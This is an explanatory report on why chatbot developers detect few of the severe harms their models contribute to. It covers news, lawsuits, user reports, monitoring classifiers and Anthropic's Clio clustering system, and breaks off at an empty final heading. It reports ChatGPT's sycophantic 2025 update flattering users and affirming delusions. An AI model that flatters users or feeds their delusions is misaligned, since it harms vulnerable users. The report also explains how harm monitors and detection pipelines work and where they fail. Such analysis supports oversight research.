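# Why AI developers see so little of the severe harm their models contribute to, and how they could see more

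## What a developer can and cannot see

The companies that develop AI chatbots have records of a great many conversations but know little about what happened to the users afterwards. This hardly matters for most conversations, but families in the United States have sued chatbot makers over suicides, delusions and, as Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, the killing of a woman by her son. A company may have the full text of such a conversation and not know that anyone was harmed.

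Downstream harm is injury or loss that happens outside the conversation with an AI system, and usually after it. Severe harm means death, serious injury, hospital admission, psychosis, or grave financial, legal or family loss. A chatbot can contribute to either without being the main cause. A channel is a route by which the developer may learn of a harm, such as the press, a lawsuit, a user's report or the company's own monitoring. The observability gap is the difference between the harms that occur and those the developer can detect. Most research on this gap concerns mental health, with much less on other severe harms such as fraud, violence and financial ruin.

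### From the conversation to the outcome

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has publicly described one case that connects a user's chats to a later attack. On 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then took her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company's automated system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

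The ban also kept OpenAI from learning anything more from that account. The attacker had used a second account, which the company's system for catching repeat violators missed. Although the detector had flagged the first account and a person had reviewed it, OpenAI found the second only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary's letter leaves open whether the chats contributed to the attack.

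Often a developer has less evidence than that. The user may stop writing, and the record looks the same whether they have recovered, lost interest or are in hospital. Other users switch to a different company's chatbot, so each developer has only part of the record and neither knows the outcome.

If the user dies, the person best placed to report the harm can't do so, and relatives may know the outcome without having access to the conversation. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted hours of his chats on YouTube, in which ChatGPT affirmed his belief that his mother was monitoring him. Collins and colleagues reported that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing her or himself, and her estate says that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history.

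Some people are harmed and never connect the harm with the chat. A man who leaves his job after weeks of a chatbot's advice may think of it as his own decision, and he may be right. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did find users who sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers could see this because the users returned to the same chat to say so. Privacy restrictions confined the study to single transcripts, so it would have missed regret expressed a week later in a new conversation or to a friend. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) identified about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. It notes that transcripts give little insight into how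 people acted on the guidance, and suggests follow-up interviews.

Better transcripts would not solve this problem. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, separate information about how people use an AI application from information about its impacts, such as adverse events and near misses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Even a complete chat log is information about usage. The impacts are recorded in hospital notes, police files and bank statements, and the organisations that keep those records do not have the chats. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations even where everyone agrees that health outcomes should be monitored.

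### People who never used the product

According to her estate, Adams never used ChatGPT and did not know what was in its replies to her son. In April 2026 another woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to produce false clinical-style reports about her and had sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). Stein and Dunlop call such people "affected people" and list them separately from users.

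A developer sees even less of the target of a scam. The scammer's request may look like one for a polite business email. The target loses money weeks later, has no account with the developer, and cannot tell which model wrote the message or whether a model wrote it at all. Anthropic lists fraud among the typical forms of abuse it sees, so it does catch some scams from the scammer's side, but feedback buttons and user surveys won't reach the target.

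### Apps, business customers and open-weight models

How much of the conversation the developer holds depends on where it took place. The developer holds nearly all of it if it took place in the company's own consumer app. ChatGPT saves ordinary chats until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Even a "temporary" chat may stay on file for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. But a company with hundreds of millions of users has to rely on classifiers to review the chats it holds. These are models that sort a message or conversation into categories such as "signs of suicidal intent". The company's staff read only a small part of the chats, flagged or not.

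Business customers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts and receive replies, so another company sits between the developer and the person typing. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The app maker receives the learners' usage data, and the company hosting the model processes it too. They write that users and app makers often expect the host to treat this data as private. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found that model providers may lack data on how people use the applications, while the app makers who have it may be unable to share it for reasons of privacy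 and competition.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can instead choose zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't store prompts or replies after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff cannot review that content, and the automated checks that do run have judged each interaction on its own. Such a check can catch an explicit threat but cannot follow a delusion that grows over weeks of separate conversations.

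Anthropic's API does not store conversations by default, but since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models because some attacks show up only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. When customers use those models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider. Even where a zero-retention arrangement applies, Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results and may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

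The 30-day rule was a problem for many regulated businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's response, which leaves the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems scan them there and send any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI is building a similar system that would show it only the category and severity of an alert.

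Both designs should help against the dangers the companies name, including cyberattacks and stolen credentials. Neither announcement mentions users whose mental state is getting worse. The 30-day window is also short compared with the time these harms can take to develop. Unless a flag had kept it longer, a 30-day log of the chats that led to the Tumbler Ridge ban would have expired long before the attack.

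Developers see the least of how their models are used when they release open-weight models. They publish the model's numerical parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company still receives the conversations. If people run it on their own machines, Stein and colleagues point out, there are many small hosts, which makes it difficult to collect usage data at scale. The developer then has no usage data to monitor and has to learn of any harm from the press, a court or a user, provided somebody can work out which model was involved.

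### The chance that a harm comes to light

Epidemiologists have a standard way of reasoning about losses of this kind, called the "burden of illness pyramid". *About FoodNet*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses it to explain how food poisoning gets into official statistics. A case is counted only if a person swallows the organism, falls ill, sees a doctor and gives a specimen, and a laboratory then tests for the right pathogen, finds it and reports it. Cases drop out at every step, so the official count at the top of the pyramid includes only those that remain.

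The same reasoning works for a harm that begins in a chat. For the developer's own monitoring to pick it up, five things have to happen, and the chance of detection is the product of their shares:

P(seen) = P(sign) × P(kept) × P(built) × P(fires) × P(reviewed)

Each share is a share of the cases that got through the previous stage. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic for 1,000 severe harms that a chatbot contributed to.

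| Stage | Share that passes | Harms left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A sign of the harm appears in the chat | 0.4 | 400 |
| The developer has kept the chat and can read it | 0.7 | 280 |
| Someone has built a detector for that kind of sign | 0.5 | 140 |
| The detector fires | 0.8 | 112 |
| A person reviews the flag | 0.3 | about 34 |

No single stage in the table looks disastrous, but together they leave about 966 of the 1,000 harms unseen. A perfect detector would raise the number seen from 34 to only 42, while reviewing every flag instead would raise it to 112. If the developer did everything right from the second stage on, it would see 400, because the other 600 harms never showed in a chat. For an open-weight model on a private machine, the second share is zero, so the developer sees none of the harms. A harm can also count as seen when reviewers have seen only a warning sign. The Tumbler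 Ridge account passed all five stages in June 2025, eight months before the outcome.

Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023) filled in such a chain with real data in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*. They estimated that in the spring of 2020 about 83% of infected people had symptoms, 43% of those met the criteria for a test, 37% of those sought care, 70% of those got a test, the test caught 79% of true infections, and 80% of positive results reached the health department. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, they estimated 18 infections for every reported case, with a plausible range of 12 to 29. They could do this because the city had surveyed residents about their symptoms, including residents who never saw a doctor. A developer with only chat logs has no equivalent survey and cannot estimate even the first share in the table.

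The fourth share, the chance that the detector flags a true case, is its sensitivity. Its specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Both matter because severe harm is rare. Prevalence is the share of a stated group that shows a condition in a stated period. The group must be stated because one user in a thousand and one conversation in a thousand are different quantities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million conversations in some week contain a true sign of crisis. A detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 800 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 9,990 conversations without one, and reviewers find a real case in fewer than one in 13 flags. That many false flags could explain a low last share in the chain.

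The shares also differ between kinds of harm, which creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely to be seen than others. Suppose scams and suicidal crises were equally common, but a crisis left a recognisable sign in the chat 40% of the time and a scam only 5%. With the other shares unchanged, the developer would see about 34 of every 1,000 crises and 4 of every 1,000 scams. Judging by its records, crises would seem eight times as common as scams.

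People who want to narrow the gap disagree about where to start. Some would examine conversations more closely, by grouping summaries of many chats or searching for signs of crisis, which can improve every stage in the table except the first. Others would study outcomes directly, by following users over time or learning from the clinicians who treat them. Another proposal is to let outsiders collect reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that people who deal with an AI system notice failures nobody had thought to look for, and that pooling their accounts makes it possible to act on them. Some people, however, think severe harms are rare and developers are missing little.

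## How severe harms have come to light

Most of what the public knows about severe harm linked to chatbots comes from reporters and lawyers for the people harmed. Developers have also learned of some cases from users who wrote to them and from their own monitoring. In 2025, harms linked to OpenAI's ChatGPT came to light through all four channels, at very different speeds.

### ChatGPT in 2025

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the episode from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

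In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said they were having wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. They said it understood them as no person ever had and was telling them about the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few deputies and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told reporters that the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar".

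On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was very sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A small group of users had tried the update before its release and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

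Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

The rollback made a version from late March, which employees called GG, the default again for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI publicly described GG as "more balanced", but Altman had already written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better than its predecessors at maths, science and coding.

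Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April after discussing it with ChatGPT for weeks. HH, the version that annoyed so many users, cannot have contributed to his death because it was released two weeks later. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. That day, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Earlier that month, it had made GPT-5, which is less validating, the default model.

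In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material, but they were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. New York Times reporters later found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

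OpenAI recognised the flattery within two days and reversed the update within about four. Adam Raine's parents filed their suit four and a half months after his death, and the Times published its count in November. Much of the difference in speed comes from how easy each problem was to see. Anybody who used HH could spot the flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot. Delusions affect a small share of users and may take weeks to develop, and the person affected may be enjoying the conversation. The rollback may have made the slower problem harder to notice, because it removed the version people were complaining about and restored an earlier one that also flattered them.

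### The press

A harm reaches the press only if somebody tells a reporter about it. The source is usually the person harmed, a relative or an employee. The reporter then has to check the story, which is much easier with a chat log, and an editor has to think readers will care.

News coverage favours deaths and strange delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a young mother in Maine whom ChatGPT told she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and an accountant in New York whom it told he was living in a computer simulation. A man who loses his savings after taking bad advice about a loan is less newsworthy, even if there are many more like him. People are also unlikely to call a newspaper if they are ashamed of what happened or still believe what the chatbot told them. If they live alone, there may be nobody to call on their behalf.

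News coverage probably also leads people to report similar cases. A family that has read about one person's delusions can recognize what happened to a relative and knows which reporter to contact. A rise in published cases can therefore reflect more publicity as well as more harm.

Reporters have one advantage over other outsiders: employees talk to them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's safety staff wanted to contact the police about the attacker and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the newspaper report and the court filing count as one piece of evidence. In this case, OpenAI's monitoring picked up the warning sign, the press reported what happened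 next, and the province took it to court.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit depends on more conditions than a news story does. The chat log has to survive, somebody has to be able to open it, a lawyer has to take the case, and there has to be an identifiable company to sue.

Adam Raine left no note, the news site Futurism reported, and his parents looked for clues. Their lawyers at Edelson PC write in the *First Amended Complaint* that without a search of his devices, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever". OpenAI disputes what that role was, but people outside the company read his chats only because of the search. If he had deleted them, or his parents had been unable to get into his account, there might have been no case.

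Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Police took charge of examining his devices, and his family went without information for three months, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father eventually found American lawyers, who sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October. The father is the first plaintiff from the Middle East in a group of 33 suits that one San Francisco judge is handling together. ChatGPT has users all over the world, so the shortage of foreign plaintiffs probably reflects access to American lawyers more than where people are harmed.

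Survivors have to recover before they can sue, because someone who is still psychotic may well think that the chatbot was right and have no wish to sue anyone. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) describes seven suits from November 2025, including some by people who alleged that ChatGPT had fed their delusions and that they had ended up with debts, ruined reputations or a forced stay in a psychiatric hospital. The same advocacy group, Tech Justice Law (2026), filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are recovering from what it calls AI-induced psychosis. The more cautious term "AI-associated psychosis" means psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use, whatever caused them.

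It is easier to sue over written advice than over a gradual change in somebody's beliefs, which may be why several suits concern medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A pastor alleges that the chatbot's advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). These cases show that the severe harms people attribute to chatbots go beyond mental health. Targets of scams are still missing from the lawsuits, since they usually can't name a company to sue.

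The number of lawsuits also depends on the law. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability. If the courts agree, lawyers may take fewer of these cases, and the number of suits could fall even if harm has not decreased.

### The suits of 2026

The San Francisco group of lawsuits began with 12 cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and had almost tripled by December. Other plaintiffs have sued in federal court and in other states. The table lists some of the main suits against OpenAI.

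| Filed | Who sued | Number of suits | What they concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents | 1 | One death |
| November 2025 | Families and survivors | 7 | Suicides and delusions among seven users |
| April 2026 | Families of Tumbler Ridge victims | 7 | One attack |
| June 2026 | Florida | 1 | Safety claims and harm to residents |
| September 2026 | People present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting | 30 | The same attack |
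| September 2026 | British Columbia | 1 | The same attack |
| October 2026 | Eight US states | 8 | Safety claims and harm to residents |
| October 2026 | Tech Justice Law's clients | 4 | Harm to four people |

Of the 59 suits in the table, 38 arise from a single attack. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that students, teachers and a principal were among the 30 who sued in early September. Their injuries are real and separate, but the 38 suits count as only one occasion on which a chatbot may have contributed to severe harm.

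The states' suits of 14 October need the same care. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately, but they share lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the complaints and finds that they have long passages in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They give examples in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice, or either helped with suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. They also mention bad tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that acted against their users' intentions.

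A state can sue over what a company told consumers, so it doesn't need a bereaved family or a chat log to bring a case. State lawsuits can therefore raise harms for which no individual would sue, but they don't necessarily bring new cases to light. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states draw on whistleblowers' warnings and OpenAI's own admissions about its agents, much of which was already public.

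OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. It added that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even if those figures are correct, they are little help in judging severe harm. The Raines' son was averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, their lawyers allege, and a few users like him would barely move the average.

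Lawsuits can reveal chat records that nobody outside the company would otherwise have read. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). In the Tumbler Ridge case, British Columbia asked for the attacker's chats and OpenAI refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). When the province sued, seven months after the attack, neither the attacker's messages nor ChatGPT's replies were public, and no court had tested the province's allegations. OpenAI has asked for dozens of the related claims to be tried in British Columbia instead.

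### User reports

For a user's report to reveal a harm, the user has to notice that something is wrong, connect it with the chatbot and tell the company. An employee then has to read the message and understand what it means.

All of this happened quickly with HH, when the problem irritated people who were on social media. The people who sent the emails of March 2025 were sharing good news rather than complaining, so an employee had to recognise possible illness in what looked like fan mail. The emails also went to the top of the company. An excited user who wrote to the ordinary support address might have received only a polite reply.

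Ratings are quicker to collect than letters, but they record whether a user liked a reply, and people can like a conversation that is harming them. Ratings made things worse with HH because OpenAI had trained the model on them.

The people missing from this channel are often those harmed most, because people who have died can't write in and some survivors never connect their loss with the chatbot.

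Employees sometimes learn of severe harms through relatives and friends. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave colleagues a talk on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. Afterwards, colleagues approached him at lunch or messaged him, and some described difficult experiences their relatives or friends had been through. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say how many of these involved ChatGPT. Still, a company is in an odd position if its staff hear such stories from their families before its monitoring team has started to look for them.

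Reports of harm to real people can also prompt a company to act when research has not. A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had suggested reminding heavy users to take breaks. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### Internal monitoring

Of the four channels, only the company's own monitoring can work when nobody outside it has noticed anything, but someone has to decide beforehand what to look for.

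In early 2025 OpenAI was mostly looking for people who meant harm. Its investigators pursued fraudsters and propagandists. The safety tests that could block a release were, in the company's words, "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. A user who is slowly losing touch with reality breaks no rules, doesn't look like an attacker, and may seem very satisfied with the product.

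The Raine case suggests that a detector can flag signs of severe harm without anyone finding out. According to the family's lawyers, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message for self-harm and flagged 377 of Adam Raine's. It scored 181 of these above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT's memory held his age, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

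If these figures are right, the company had logged the warning signs long before his death, but that does not mean anyone had read them. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described a team of human reviewers for conversations in which users were planning to harm other people, but no such review for users at risk of harming themselves. It said that ChatGPT would direct those users to crisis lines and that the company did not refer their cases to the police, to respect their privacy.

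OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", as Michigan Public (2026) reported from the families' suits, so people at the company read the chats. The signals in Adam Raine's chats seem to have reached only the stage just before this human review.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and no company could have a person read every message that mentions suicide. Many of those messages come from people who are grieving, writing fiction or worried about a friend. But a reviewer who looked only at accounts with several scores above 90% and a rising weekly count of flags would have had far fewer chats to read, and by the lawyers' figures Adam's would have been among them.

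The same figures show why scoring messages one at a time isn't enough. The lawyers allege that the last photograph Adam sent, which showed the means he was about to use, received a self-harm score of 0%. A person who had read the earlier messages would have understood the photograph immediately. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that some harmful content had got through because the classifier underestimated how serious it was.

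In its answer to the suit, OpenAI wrote that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it, and that people in his life had ignored him when he reached out to them. The chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm, as Futurism reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was trying "to find fault in everyone else", according to Carrier Management (2025).

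The two sides dispute what caused the death, but they are closer than they seem on whether the risk could be detected. OpenAI says ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help more than 100 times. If so, it was responding to signs of risk in his chats each time.

By November 2025 the company had started searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive an alert if their child showed signs of planning self-harm.

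### Are these cases only anecdotes?

One objection to this evidence is that reporters and lawyers choose the most shocking cases. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, some of them would have become psychotic or suicidal anyway, and a few dozen stories can't show that the product is dangerous. OpenAI made a narrower version of this objection in the Raine case, writing that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats and left out context.

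The objection is right about frequency. If reporters find one in ten of the crises that occur during conversations with ChatGPT, the Times's 50 cases represent 500. If they find one in a thousand, the same cases represent 50,000. We can't tell from the cases which rate is closer to the truth, and collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't help.

The way chat logs come to light is a reason to doubt estimates of how common a harm is, but a much weaker reason to think there is no problem. One authentic log is enough to show that ChatGPT can give a suicidal teenager dangerous information after months of warning signs, however the log was found. The developer can fix that behaviour without knowing how common it is.

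Showing that the chatbot contributed to the outcome is harder. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, since people already at risk are the most easily harmed, but they do give the defence another possible cause to cite. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer clients who were well beforehand, and the Habib family's lawyers stress that Mathias had no history of mental health problems. If lawyers choose clients this way, court cases will make it look as though chatbots mostly harm healthy people, even if most of those harmed were already ill.

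We should be careful about drawing conclusions from patterns in the published cases. Many involve long conversations, a flattering chatbot and a user who withdraws from other people. These harms may usually develop that way, or reporters and lawyers may have learned to look for cases like these. If the second explanation is right, harms that develop differently will not reach the news or the courts. To find out, we need to look at conversations that nobody has complained about.

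## The case for clustering conversations

Developers already have the conversations that nobody has complained about, and clustering lets them study those conversations in bulk. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, software groups the summaries by similarity, and analysts look at the groups instead of the transcripts.

The best argument for clustering is that analysts don't have to know beforehand what they are looking for. If OpenAI had clustered a sample of ordinary chats in early 2025, when it was mostly looking for fraud and propaganda, the users who thought ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe might have shown up as their own group, even if nobody had complained.

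Clustering conversations is also cheap. At Anthropic, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations with it cost $48.81.

### How Clio works

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and extracts attributes, called "facets", from each one. Ordinary software computes some facets, such as the number of turns. A model works out the others, such as the language, the user's request, or how concerning the conversation looks on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2024 a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each transcript and described the user's request in at most two sentences.

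Clio then converts each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. Descriptions with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, even if they share few words.

An algorithm called k-means sorts these points into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats this until the clusters settle. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

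Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i, and c(i) is the centre nearest to it. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, even if it fits badly. The analysts choose the number of clusters, k, which can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they could help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic would escape notice.

Next, a larger model describes each cluster. In 2024 this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, then wrote a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words.

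Nobody can look through thousands of cluster names, so Clio finally arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories for nearby clusters, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. It repeats this until the top level has only a few dozen categories. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map, and colour it by another facet, such as the concern score.

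Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one, a user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Clio put this chat in a cluster called "Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life". Two levels up, the chat fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", along with a question about using less graphics-card power to train a language model.

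### The privacy layers

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises the conversations has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well as conversations because one person can have hundreds of conversations. The model that describes the clusters has similar privacy instructions. Finally, an automated auditor scores each cluster's name and description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes anything that scores below 3. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow down who is being described to a few thousand people.

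Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations at different stages of processing. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, some of which contained invented private details. But Claude models did both the writing and the auditing, so every layer could miss the same kind of private detail.

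The auditor does not remove distressing subjects. Its instructions give the top privacy score to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, as long as nothing in it identifies the person. If the research version of Clio hides a severe harm, the minimum cluster size is the more likely cause.

Anthropic also runs a safety version of Clio without the minimum cluster size or the audit of cluster descriptions. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company can link these results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff may see them.

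### What the 2024 tests found

To check whether Clio's clusters were accurate, the researchers created 19,476 conversations whose subjects they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then whole conversations, with varied tones and lengths, in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that fitted it best. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

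Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about dangerous or unethical subjects. Tamkin and colleagues think this was partly because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic examples, and partly because some of the 18 categories overlapped.

The 94% is good evidence that Clio can sort common subjects. The categories had almost a thousand chats each on average, so the test doesn't show whether Clio would notice a subject that came up ten times. The chats also didn't come from people whose lives were going wrong. The researchers checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of which Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. This matters because many known cases of severe harm involve very long conversations.

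Clio also helped check other detectors. The researchers compared Claude's concern scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers, cluster by cluster, across 500,000 conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements showed where the classifiers might be wrong. The classifiers often flagged harmless requests for CV help, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for it to be translated, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

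Finding errors like these can help developers build detectors for patterns they had overlooked and fix detectors that miss cases. It can also reduce the time reviewers spend on false alarms. The comparison still depends on how Claude rates concern. Its scores tracked human ratings well on the 200 conversations (a correlation of 0.84), but a model scoring conversations for danger could easily give a low score to one in which a cheerful user has a growing delusion.

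The safety version of Clio had its clearest successes against organised abuse. It found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, and the abuse became obvious only when many nearly identical requests appeared in one cluster. Severe harm to users is harder to find this way because there are fewer cases and they resemble each other less.

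### How Anthropic has used it since

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights and uses newer models than it did in the 2024 tests. Sharma and colleagues used it to study disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers received only clusters and counts. METR's sample came from the weeks around a model release, to compare usage before and after. A developer could use the same design to check whether conversations about a topic such as secret messages from the chatbot become more common after an update.

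The pilot also showed that the method can easily produce misleading results. Claude answers a researcher's question about every conversation, and a badly worded question produces misleading categories. These are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

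Questions about harm are especially risky because if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even where there was none. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to pick out the relevant conversations with a separate classifier before clustering. The instructions for naming clusters also favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so researchers should investigate a worrying name rather than report it as a measurement of harm.

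The system can count rare things if analysts know what to ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002%, or at most about five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Anthropic presumably got this figure by counting answers to a preset question, since five conversations would make a very small cluster.

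### Why rare harms disappear

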